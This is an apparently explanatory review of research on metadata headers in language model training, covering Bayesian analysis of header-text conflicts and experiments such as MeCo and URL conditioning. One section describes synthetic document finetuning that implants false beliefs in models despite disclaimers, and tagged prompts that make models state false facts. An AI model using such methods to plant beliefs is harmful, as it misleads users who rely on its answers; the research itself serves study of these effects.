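# Which signal wins when a metadata header conflicts with document content

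## What is a metadata header, and when does it conflict with the text below it?

A metadata header is text above a document that states its source, author, date or quality. Examples include a byline, a web address above an article, a popularity rating above a file of code, and a notice that the page below is fake. The text after the header is the body.

A metadata header usually matches the text below it, as when an encyclopedia's web address appears above an encyclopedia entry. They sometimes conflict because someone has mislabeled a file, forged an address, or swapped the header to test which one a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) follows.

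The question arose from proposals to steer such models with provenance tags. For instance, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggested marking training text with its date and web address so that a user could later request text from a chosen source. This works only if the model follows the tag.

### How a header reaches a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In one example, the model is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and lower probabilities to "your" and "that". To generate text, the model picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the string, and repeats. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

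A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. It works through an enormous corpus, mostly web pages, predicting each token in turn. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Prompting involves no training. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network, not the weights.

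A header can enter at any of these points. In pretraining, the simplest way is to put it in front of every document. An ordinary model learns the probability of a text x as a product of next-token predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

With a header c in front, every factor also depends on c:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

Metadata conditioning means training a language model on documents with metadata headers above the text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters this way in *CTRL*. They called the headers control codes because a user could type one at the start of a prompt to steer the output. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above a document and scored the model only on its predictions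 of the body. The header therefore gains influence only as far as it helps predict the text below it.

Models trained only on text with headers do worse without them. Gao and colleagues therefore end pretraining with a cooldown, a last stage on documents that have no headers. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on a model for programming, avoids the same problem by attaching each piece of metadata to a file with probability 0.2.

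Developers have tried many kinds of header. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares full web addresses, scores for educational quality, and labels for topic and format. In the training recipe of *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), every code file opens with its repository name and file path, which are again left out of the scoring.

In finetuning, a header works the same way mechanically, but the researcher usually writes it for a specific purpose, such as a tag that marks some statements as reliable or a warning that a document is false. In a prompt, the header is part of the context, and the model's response to it depends on what the model learned about such lines in earlier training.

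Take this unfinished document:

> Octopuses have three hearts. Two of them pump blood through the gills, and the third

Here it is under three headers, with an invented but plausible continuation for each:

| Header | Continuation |
|---|---|
| URL: en.wikipedia.org | circulates it to the rest of the body. |
| URL: boards.4chan.org | one is for the crab it just ate lol |
| Author: Ruth Pedersen, marine physiologist | stopped beating in our recordings whenever the animal swam. |

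Real models do behave like this. Keskar and colleagues gave their model the words "A knife" under two control codes. Under the horror code, it wrote a story with a scream and a weeping spider, and under the product review code, it wrote a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. Neither header conflicts with the text, because "A knife" fits a horror story and a product review equally well.

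### Three kinds of conflict

A header conflicts with the body below it when some other header would have made that body much more probable. The test compares headers because any particular page of text has a minute probability under any header. Conflict comes in degrees, and it is asymmetric. A stream of forum slang in an encyclopedia is much more surprising than a correct sentence about octopus hearts on an anonymous forum.

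*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) defines metadata as information about a document's source, style or human preference that is "not directly observable" from the document itself. The body still contains clues to all of these, and those clues can conflict with the header in three main ways.

The first is style. Suppose the encyclopedia's address appears above "octopuses got 3 hearts lmao, two for the gills n one for everything else". The claims are all true, so only the register is wrong for an encyclopedia, and a few tokens are enough to show it.

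A conflict over quality is harder to spot. StarCoder's headers include the number of stars a code repository has on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and mark the projects they like. The headers group these counts into five bands, from 0 to more than 1,000. If the top band appears above a tidy function that should return the average of a list but divides by the wrong number, a reader has to work through the code to find the fault. The conflict is also weak, because stars measure the popularity of a whole project. A high count makes good code more likely, but any one file in a popular project can still contain bugs.

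A conflict of claims can be invisible on the page. "Octopuses have a single heart, which pumps blood through the gills and the body" is false, but it reads like normal encyclopedia prose. If it appears under the encyclopedia's address, a model can detect the conflict with the header only if it has something to check the claim against. That may be its parametric memory, which is the information it learned in training, or another passage in the prompt that gives the number of hearts as three. A contradiction with either one is a knowledge conflict. If the model has no information about the subject, it can't distinguish a false statement under a trusted source from a true one.

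Warnings are similar to this last kind but don't fit it neatly. If a header labels the document below as false, readers should expect a false body, so by the strict definition there is no conflict. But the body still presents as fact what the header denies. Since the disagreement is over what to believe, it makes sense to treat it as a conflict of claims.

Outside the laboratory, the three kinds of mismatch usually occur together, because a forum post under a forged encyclopedia address is likely to be slangy, careless and wrong. Such documents are poor experimental material because nobody can tell which mismatch caused the result. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) addressed this in *Whose Facts Win?* by putting competing facts into plain tables, which removes style from the comparison.

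### What it means for a signal to win

Suppose a model is given the encyclopedia's address and the slangy octopus text. We could measure at least three things, and the results might differ.

One is what the model writes next, described by p(next tokens | header, body so far). The header wins if the model returns to encyclopedia prose instead of continuing the body's slang.

Another is how the model judges the document or answers questions about it, written as p(answer | header, body, question). The question might be "How credible is this?" or "How many hearts does an octopus have?" Schuster and colleagues measured this in 13 models. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and asked a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. They then attributed each table to a source and recorded how far the answer probabilities moved. Eleven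 of the 13 models favored both kinds of institutional source (government bodies and newspapers) over both private individuals and social media users. The two versions were designed to be equally plausible, so the experiment tests sources against each other, not a header against its own body.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significantly opposite to the one the models had shown when answering questions. Credibility ratings therefore don't quite measure which source a model will rely on.

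The remaining thing to measure is what the model absorbs when it trains on the document. After training, we compute p(answer | question) with the new weights, leaving both the header and the body out of the prompt. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) uses "internalize" to mean that the model treats the content of a training example as true when it later answers related questions. In the paper's example, a model that has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will direct a tourist looking for the tower to Rome. The header wins in this sense if it controls how much of the body the model internalizes, so that the model internalizes the same sentence more strongly under a trustworthy tag than under a dubious one.

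A header can win in one of these senses and lose in another. The clearest case is in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of synthetic document finetuning. In that method, researchers generate thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat a chosen falsehood as true, and then train a model on them to implant the belief. In one variant, every document began with a line saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false.

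When the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false, so the header won. The researchers then finetuned models on the same documents, disclaimer included, and asked ordinary questions about the subject. The header lost for plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, because the disclaimer made little or no difference to how often the model affirmed them. It did reduce belief in egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so its effect also depended on what the body claimed.

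Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model fails to recognise the disclaimer during training, though it can, or recognises it and learns the content anyway. In either case, testing what a model can recognise is a poor way to predict what it will learn.

### Trained headers and source labels

Headers also differ in whether a model has been trained on them. With a trained header, the model has learned from many examples what that kind of header implies about the text below it. A source label is a header or attribution in a prompt that names the outlet, institution or person behind a passage. A label such as "Source: Reuters" first appears to the model in a prompt, as a few more words of context.

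Hubinger and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between an article observed at nytimes.com and a prompt that merely contains the words "New York Times". Anyone can type those words, but in a pretraining corpus the address records where a crawler found the page. The address is therefore almost always correct, and a model trained on it can reasonably rely on it. A general model's training data includes outlet names used honestly, carelessly and in jokes, so the model should presumably give them less weight.

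Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each of ten test tasks and put it in front of the questions. The average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 for a model trained with metadata headers, and from 55.7 to 55.8 for a model trained without them. These are small changes from single training runs. Putting Wikipedia's address in the prompt made both models produce less toxic text, though the effect was larger in the model trained with headers.

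*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a much bigger gap. It tested false statements placed inside a special tag in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The belief rate was 0.09 before any training on the tag. After finetuning on documents covering ten thousand tagged facts, it was 0.86 for statements the model had not seen in training. An answer counts as belief only if the model acts on the false statement without mentioning the tag or the prompt. The 0.09 therefore doesn't mean that the original model ignored the tag, because when it went along with a statement, it almost always said where the statement had come from. The finetuned model mostly stated them as fact without naming a source.

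Results about source labels therefore do not necessarily apply to trained headers, or vice versa. Few published experiments train a model with headers and then test it on deliberately wrong ones. Most evidence on trained headers comes from cases where header and body agree, while disagreement has mostly been studied in general models reading labels in a prompt.

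## What would an ideal predictor do when header and text disagree?

An ideal predictor has accurate figures for how often each kind of source produces each kind of text and how often headers are wrong. It combines these figures using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. No real model is quite like this, but the ideal gives a definite answer to compare real models' answers with.

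### The odds formula

Suppose the encyclopedia's address appears above a page of forum slang, and there are only two explanations. Either the page really is an encyclopedia entry (E), or it is a forum post that someone mislabeled (F). The posterior odds are how probable one explanation is relative to the other once the evidence has been counted. With c for the header and x for the body:

p(E | c, x) / p(F | c, x) = [p(E | c) / p(F | c)] × [p(x | E) / p(x | F)]

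The first bracket is the odds of E against F given the header alone. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the body is if E is true than if F is true. The formula assumes that once the source is known, the header gives no further information about the body.

If 1% of the pages with this address are mislabeled, the header gives odds of 99 to 1 for "encyclopedia". If each slangy sentence is three times as probable on a forum as in an encyclopedia, four of them leave "encyclopedia" slightly more likely, at 99 to 81. A fifth makes "forum" more likely, at 243 to 99. If only one page in 10,000 is mislabeled, the odds start at 9,999 to 1, and it takes nine such sentences to make "forum" more likely (3⁹ = 19,683).

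| Slangy sentences read | Probability of "forum", 1% of headers wrong | Probability of "forum", 0.01% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 71% | 2% |
| 8 | 99% | 40% |
| 9 | more than 99% | 66% |

The relevant error rate is the share of pages carrying an address that don't belong under it, which can be very different from the share of forum posts that are mislabeled. Suppose forum posts outnumber encyclopedia entries by 1,000 to 1, and 1% of the posts get the encyclopedia's address by mistake. Then ten forum posts carry that address for every genuine entry, so a header with that address is usually wrong, even though the labeling process gets 99% of forum posts right.

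A ratio of 3 to 1 is low for slang. The word "lmao" is probably hundreds of times more common on forums than in encyclopedias, so a single use could outweigh a 99 to 1 header. When the text conflicts with the header in its quality or claims, the odds shift much more slowly. A well-written false sentence has a ratio close to 1 if the predictor can't check it, so even a page of them would barely change the odds.

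### Sentences are not independent evidence

Multiplying by three for every sentence assumes that the sentences are independent once the source is known. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *From Prompts to Posteriors* when they write the posterior as a product of likelihoods. The assumption is reasonable for repeated laboratory measurements, but the sentences on a page share a writer, a topic and a mood. An encyclopedia entry that opens in slang will probably continue in slang, so the next slangy sentence is less surprising under E than the first.

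The exact calculation takes the ratio for each sentence given all the sentences before it. If the ratios were 3, 2 and 1.3, three sentences would multiply the odds by about 8, whereas the simple count gives 27. The simple count therefore overstates how quickly the body outweighs the header.

A common shortcut is to raise every likelihood to a power below 1, so that each item counts for less. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this in a system where a language model revises a forecast as evidence arrives. With a power of one half, each slangy sentence counts for √3, or about 1.7. It then takes nine sentences instead of five for the forum to overcome the 99 to 1 header, and 17 instead of nine to overcome the stronger one. But the theory doesn't supply the right power. In the forecasting system, it was fitted to the same sample of forecasts.

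### A wrong label or a quotation?

A genuine encyclopedia entry might contain several slangy sentences in a row because it is quoting a forum post. Adding this third explanation changes the result quite a lot. Suppose the starting probabilities are 97% for an ordinary entry, 1% for a mislabeled post and 2% for an entry quoting a post, and each slangy sentence is three times as probable under the last two as under the first.

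| Explanation | Before the body | After five sentences | After ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry | 97% | 12% | less than 0.1% |
| Mislabeled post | 1% | 29% | 33% |
| Quotation | 2% | 59% | 67% |

After five sentences, the ordinary entry has lost most of its probability, but the header is still more likely right than wrong, because a quotation could appear at that address. The odds of quotation to mislabeling are still 2 to 1, and more of the same text won't change those odds if both explanations predict it equally well.

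They do predict different text afterwards. A mislabeled post should continue in slang until it ends, while a quotation should close and give way to encyclopedia prose. An ideal predictor averages over the explanations:

p(next | c, x) = Σ p(next | explanation, x) · p(explanation | c, x)

Suppose a quotation of this length has a one in five chance of ending at the next full stop, and an ordinary entry would certainly return to normal prose. The next sentence is then encyclopedic with probability 0.12 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 24%. The predictor therefore expects more slang, even though it gives the header a 71% chance of being correct. An experimenter who looked only at the continuation would conclude that the body had won, but asking where the page came from would favor the header.

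A sixth slangy sentence would be slight evidence against a quotation, because one time in five the quotation would have stopped before it. Punctuation is much stronger evidence. An opening quotation mark, or a lead-in such as "one user wrote", could establish that the passage is a quotation before the slang begins.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists other explanations that a capable model might consider when an observation looks too unlikely. The text could be fiction or parody, a prompt that someone wrote to extract a prediction, or the work of another AI system. How likely each explanation is depends on the state of the world as well as on the text. In one of the paper's examples, an exceptionally strong game of chess suggested exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly suggested a computer. The paper's main remedy is to supply more observations that fit the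 intended explanation well and the others badly, such as reports about the same document from other reliable sources. Repeating the original header would presumably help much less, since someone who forged the header could also forge the repetition.

### Headers that never err

Suppose that every training page with the encyclopedia's address was an encyclopedia page. The header's odds are then 1 to 0, and the result depends on whether encyclopedia pages ever contain slang. If they occasionally do, the formula still works, and the header wins no matter how much slang the body contains, because every other explanation started at probability zero. The predictor concludes that it is reading a strange entry or a quotation. If encyclopedia pages never contain slang, the body has probability zero under "encyclopedia" as well. The mismatch is then impossible under every explanation, and the formula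 divides zero by zero.

A real network will still produce some continuation. The reason that training doesn't determine which one is visible in the mathematics of the training objective. A model's log loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that text. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write the average excess loss of a model π over the ideal predictor ξ as:

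D(ξ ‖ π) = Σ ξ(x) · log [ξ(x) / π(x)]

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only when π matches ξ, which is why training pushes a network toward the Bayesian predictor. But each text x is weighted by ξ(x), its probability in training, so a text with probability zero adds nothing. If slang never appeared under the encyclopedia's address in training, two networks could make completely different predictions for that combination and both have a perfect training score.

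An ideal predictor can avoid the problem by treating the error rate as unknown, so that enough conflicting text can still outweigh a header that has always been correct. If it starts with every error rate equally likely and then sees N correct headers in a row, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(N + 2). After 9,998 correct headers, that chance is one in 10,000, and the earlier count of nine sentences applies again. After a million correct headers, the count rises only to 13.

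It isn't clear that networks generalise this way, and the evidence from small models is mixed. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on sequences of 64 symbols, where each symbol stood for a fixed pair of hidden values. In one test they shuffled the symbols, so the code that had always worked in training was now wrong. A Bayesian predictor that knows only the training data keeps using the old code, however long the sequence gets. The transformer kept using it too. In one setting, its measured penalty after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits per token, close to the lasting penalty of 2.237 that the theory predicted.

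However, *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar et al., 2024) found that transformers can generalise to kinds of mathematical function that were absent from their training, which a strict Bayesian predictor would not do. A network might therefore keep trusting a header that had never been wrong, or abandon it sooner than the formula allows.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes keeping all training metadata as genuine as possible and using invented headers only at test time. Genuine labels raise the odds that a predictor will favor the header over conflicting text, but they also remove every example of what should follow a wrong header. The paper expects invented headers to be harmless if the model has learned to predict only its training data, but says they might cause trouble if it has learned to predict any similar stream of text.

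### Do language models infer the source this way?

The best-known argument that they do concerns in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the most probability on "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this ability comes from predicting coherent documents. Each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that shapes all of its sentences. A model that wants low loss has to work out the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

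p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

In Xie and colleagues' analysis, each example in the prompt adds a log-likelihood ratio, and the weight of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The analysis doesn't cover headers, but it extends to them naturally. The kind of source is a hidden concept, the header is early evidence of it, and the body provides the rest of the evidence.

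They proved that the model's predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format removes. They assumed that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators, and that the network has learned this distribution exactly. They also assumed that every token has some probability under the right concept, which excludes the impossible mismatch described above. In experiments on such artificial text, transformers did learn in context, and this depended crucially on the hidden concepts.

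Later experiments with known answers mostly support the idea. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, and the network's input did not identify which. After four tokens, their four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal predictor. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compared transformers trained on several toy tasks with a Bayesian model, which predicted their outputs almost perfectly.

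Critics doubt that this carries over to real language models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so researchers can't distinguish a model that follows Bayes' rule from one with good heuristics or memorised templates. That seems right, and it applies to headers. Nobody knows how probable each page is under each source, so experimenters can check the direction and rough shape of the Bayesian predictions but rarely the exact numbers.

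Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test whether models are Bayesian without needing the true posterior. Suppose a model sees 50 coin tosses and predicts a later one. If it first invents the tosses in between, its average prediction should stay the same, because invented data contain no new information. This is called the martingale property, and any Bayesian predictor has it when the order of the data is irrelevant. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With coin tosses, most models passed when they invented 25 tosses and failed more often when they invented 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

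These were 2023-era models working mostly on strings of numbers, and prose differs because the order of its sentences carries information. But headers raise a similar worry. When a model continues a slangy page, its own sentences become part of the body. On average, they should leave its estimate of the source unchanged. A model that treats them as new evidence could gradually shift its estimate toward "forum" because of slang it wrote itself.

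In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order, but they treat this as a measurable increase in log loss, not a refutation of the Bayesian view. They traced the effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. The predictions were still closer to the Bayesian answer than to a simple estimate from observed frequencies. So models may be approximately Bayesian with a bias from position, at least on the simple prediction tasks they studied.

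Newer models can also do the calculation explicitly. Filbry and colleagues described an invented world of eight protein classes to models, gave them starting probabilities and the chances of every experimental result, and asked for updated probabilities after each experiment. Without reasoning (working written out before the answer), the models diverged from Bayes' rule after a few experiments, and recent models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro approximated the answer well by writing and running code.

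A reasoning model could presumably apply the odds formula to a suspicious header if someone asked where the page came from. But it would have to estimate the likelihoods itself, whereas Filbry and colleagues supplied them. A model that only continues the page doesn't work through the formula, so its behavior probably resembles the weaker results.

This doesn't cover what a model learns by training on a mislabeled document. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* points out that even if a model makes good Bayesian predictions in context, it doesn't follow that gradient training updates its weights in a Bayesian way. An ideal reasoner would discount a document marked as false, but the models in Slocum and colleagues' study absorbed plausible falsehoods despite the disclaimer.

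### Reliability, length and position

A header's influence on an ideal predictor should grow with the logarithm of the header's reliability. If each conflicting sentence counts against the header by 3 to 1, each tenfold cut in the header's error rate means that it takes about two more such sentences to override it. A web address seen in training should therefore withstand more conflicting text than an outlet name typed into a prompt.

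The length of the body should matter even more, because the header's contribution is fixed while the body's keeps growing. The change should also be abrupt. With a 1% error rate, the probability of "forum" rises from 21% to 71% between the third and fifth sentences.

Real models seem to switch from the header to the text later than an ideal predictor would. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with up to 128 questions answered as a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how readily Llama 3.1 8B adopted it. In their paper, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the log odds fit the same sum of starting odds and evidence, and the model switched suddenly, as the formula predicts. But the evidence from N examples grew as N^(1−α), with α above zero, so each further example added less. If α were one half, the forum would need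 18 sentences to overcome a 99 to 1 header, instead of five. Training with headers may delay the switch further, since it made models worse at inferring the source from short texts, though not from long ones, in the artificial-grammar experiments in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*

Position should not affect an ideal predictor's final estimate, because multiplying the odds in a different order gives the same result. An address at the bottom of the page should count as much as one at the top, although it comes too late to help predict the text above it. Position matters only when it is itself informative. For example, if headers always came first in training, an address at the bottom looks more like a citation than a label.

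*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests inserting metadata tags at random points in the training text, which would remove that difference. Researchers could then also measure the evidence in the body separately, by taking a page with no header, opening a tag after each sentence, and seeing which address the model fills in.

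## What do models trained with headers learn to use them for?

An ideal predictor uses a header as evidence about where a text came from. A real network may learn to use headers differently during training. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies that added headers to make pretraining more efficient, then measured how well the models did on ordinary tests. Those studies weren't designed to examine conflicts between headers and content.

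### Training with addresses, then without them

Gao and colleagues call their method metadata conditioning then cooldown, or MeCo. Each document carries its domain name for the first 90% of training, and the cooldown removes the names for the last 10%. The researchers excluded header tokens from the loss because including them in early trials made the models slightly worse at downstream tasks. Training otherwise continues unchanged into the cooldown, so the learning rate keeps falling on the same schedule and the optimizer keeps its state.

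In the main experiment, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text, with headers on all but the last 16 billion. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt and no headers. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 after training on the same amount of text, and needed 240 billion tokens, 50% more, to reach 56.7.

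The one-point gain is small and uneven, with scores rising by 5.2 on a set of elementary science questions and falling by 1.6 on a test of social reasoning. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of the ordinary model's training three times on different data, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.1. Those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so this probably understates how much separate runs would differ. More persuasive evidence is that MeCo scored higher at all four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three collections of text, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

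The header-trained model was no better at predicting text, which is what training optimizes, so any gains it made were elsewhere. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the one with more data.

When Gao and colleagues skipped the cooldown and trained a model only on text with addresses, its average score when tested without them dropped to 50.3. About three quarters of the net loss came from two of the ten tests. A test of common sense fell from 64.8 to 37.2 and one of difficult science questions from 42.7 to 28.8, while a test of resistance to popular misconceptions rose by 5.8. I would expect the damage to be more even if the model had simply learned less. Mixing the 10% of header-free text in throughout training gave an average of 56.4, so a model mainly needs to see some text without headers,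 and the timing matters less.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, measured the same dependence in models trained on news articles. Their headers gave each article's web address, country and continent, and there was no cooldown. For one matched pair of models with a billion parameters, they computed perplexity on 1,000 new articles:

| | Header at test | No header at test |
|---|---|---|
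| Trained with headers | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Trained without headers | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Removing the header raised perplexity by about 12% for the header-trained model and about 1% for the other model. The header-trained model had lower perplexity than the other with a header and higher perplexity without one, although their error ranges overlap in both cases. It seems to have learned to get from the header some of what the other model infers from the text.

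### A web address or a random string

Gao and colleagues then replaced every domain name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using the same string for all pages from the same domain. The average was again 56.7.

At the start of training, a header such as "en.wikipedia.org" has no meaning to the network. It acquires its effect because it keeps appearing above a certain kind of text, which the network learns to predict. A random string above the same pages can acquire the same effect. For faster training, then, the useful part of a header is that it groups related pages and separates them from others.

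A random string lacks the pieces that real addresses share, such as ".edu" or "forum", which let a model guess what to expect from a domain it has never seen. These shared pieces are presumably why invented addresses can work in a prompt. Gao and colleagues tested the random-string model after its cooldown and without headers, so their result doesn't show how well random strings would steer a model.

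The groups have to be fairly small. Full addresses gave 56.8, about the same as domain names, but the ending alone, such as "org", gave 56.2. Keeping the most common domains and marking the rest "unknown" also reduced the gain. Topic labels of two or three words, written by another language model, gave 56.6, but producing them took about as much computing as pretraining the model.

Gao and colleagues offer two guesses about the cause. The network may learn which groups of documents are worth learning from and give them more weight, or it may organize what it learns better without identifying which groups are good. Random strings used as headers are compatible with both guesses, since a network could learn from a group's contents that the group is good.

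The result also implies that a random-string header placed above the wrong page can pull the model away from that page only toward the kind of text that appeared under the string in training. A domain's reputation for accuracy would matter only if it showed in the pages themselves. With real addresses, the model may also have read what other people write about the outlet, but the gain from MeCo didn't depend on that.

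### Which headers speed up training

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested web addresses, quality scores, and topic and format labels as headers. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A classifier assigned the quality scores, from 0 to 5, and the labels combined 24 topics with 24 formats. A random 10% of the text had an empty header throughout training, in place of a cooldown.

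Only URL headers improved the models' scores. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with URLs averaged 47.8 on nine tests, against 46.7 for an ordinary model, and it had matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Models trained with quality scores and topic labels averaged 46.6 and 46.7. With no examples in the prompt, URLs made little difference (46.9 against 46.7). The paper also tried MeCo's schedule and found no improvement (46.7). It's hard to say why, because the data, models and testing software all differed from those of Gao and colleagues.

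A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the other headers also help when they are more detailed. The pages in this dataset all had rounded quality scores of at least 3, so the original header could take only three values. *Beyond URLs* multiplied the unrounded scores by ten, which gave headers from 25 to 50. With these, the model matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, as it had with addresses, and finished at 47.3. Free-form topic labels also reached 47.3. The earlier negative result therefore applies to coarse labels, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that "org" is too broad.

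But a header with more information isn't always better. When Fan and colleagues put the address and the fine-grained score in the same header, the model learned faster at first but finished at about the level of a model trained without headers. They observed that it didn't seem to use either signal consistently. I don't think the grouping explanation accounts for this, since two good labels should define the groups at least as well as one.

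Fan and colleagues also trained models with separate parts of the address. The whole address scored 47.7, the domain alone 47.2, and the rest of the address 46.9. The opening "https://" received most of the network's attention, but training with only that part scored 46.6, no better than training without an address. The last part of an address often summarizes the page, as in "/wiki/Bill_Gates", so the network can copy words from it, and this may be some of what it learns to do with addresses. Fan and colleagues think this copying is why full addresses, unlike the other headers, make training loss fall visibly faster.

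Two further results suggest that headers can help without giving the network any information in advance. In one, the header was the same five new tokens above every document, so it couldn't distinguish one page from another, yet the average rose to 47.1. The network's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality. In the other, the header came after the document, and the model had to predict it. Fine-grained topic labels in that position gave 47.3, the same as in front. This trains the model to infer the label from the text, which it would need to do to notice a wrong header.

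Developers have also used headers in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training on documents that open with their content type, language, domain and source. The developers included the header tokens in the training loss at first and later excluded them, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use them.

### Faster training and steering are different things

A header that doesn't speed up training may still be good for steering. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the coarse topic and format labels that had failed to speed anything up gave the best control over what the model wrote. The method computes the scores for the next token twice, with and without the header, and then exaggerates the difference:

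score = score without header + γ · (score with header − score without header)

A header has its normal strength when γ is 1, and higher values give it more weight. GPT-4o rated continuations that models generated at γ = 1.5 for 50 unfinished sentences about health. The model trained on topic labels scored 9.07 out of 10, against 7.66 for an ordinary model given the same label. With a medical news address as the header, the model trained on addresses scored 8.70 and the ordinary model 8.12. At γ = 1, the address made no real difference to the address-trained model's score (8.14 with it, 8.19 without). The ordinary model did better than the header-trained one when the header was a quality score and the subject was history.

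One example from the paper is close to a header conflict. The prompt was "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", and the header called the text a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At normal strength, the model first followed the prompt, writing that his assassins feared he would threaten their power, and then followed the header, describing what Romans wore. With γ at 2, it wrote that he was killed because "of his taste in makeup", and with γ at 4, because he wore too much jewelry. These are single continuations chosen to illustrate the method, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

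Models can also use headers to answer questions that the text leaves open. Mukherjee and colleagues collected 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", and asked each one under two countries' headers. They counted a success when the model's preference moved to the right answer in both cases. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with headers succeeded on 24.1% of the questions, and the model trained without them on 21.4%. At 1 billion, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. The prompts also named the country in plain words, which helps explain how the models trained without headers could switch at all. Most of the ability came from reading the prompt, and training with headers added 2.7 percentage points at the larger size and 1.8 at the smaller.

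### An artificial language with 32 grammars

The tests so far measure what a model does with its headers. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, by Higuchi and colleagues, looks most closely at how training with headers affects a model's reading of the text. They used an artificial language, so they knew exactly which source had produced each text.

Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished text is between 32 and 243 symbols long. Each round has two alternative sets of rules, and the choice between them is random for each text, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The header lists the five choices, for example 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

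Higuchi and colleagues trained small transformers on headers that revealed none of the choices, the first one, the first three, or all five. Half of the training texts had the header, and the other half had blank tokens in its place. As in MeCo, only the text counted toward the loss.

They first compared how well the models predicted new texts. The models did much better when they could see the headers. When the headers were blank, how a model had been trained made no difference. The four models' losses differed by 0.0005 or less at each of the five positions they checked, from the start of the text to the 50th token.

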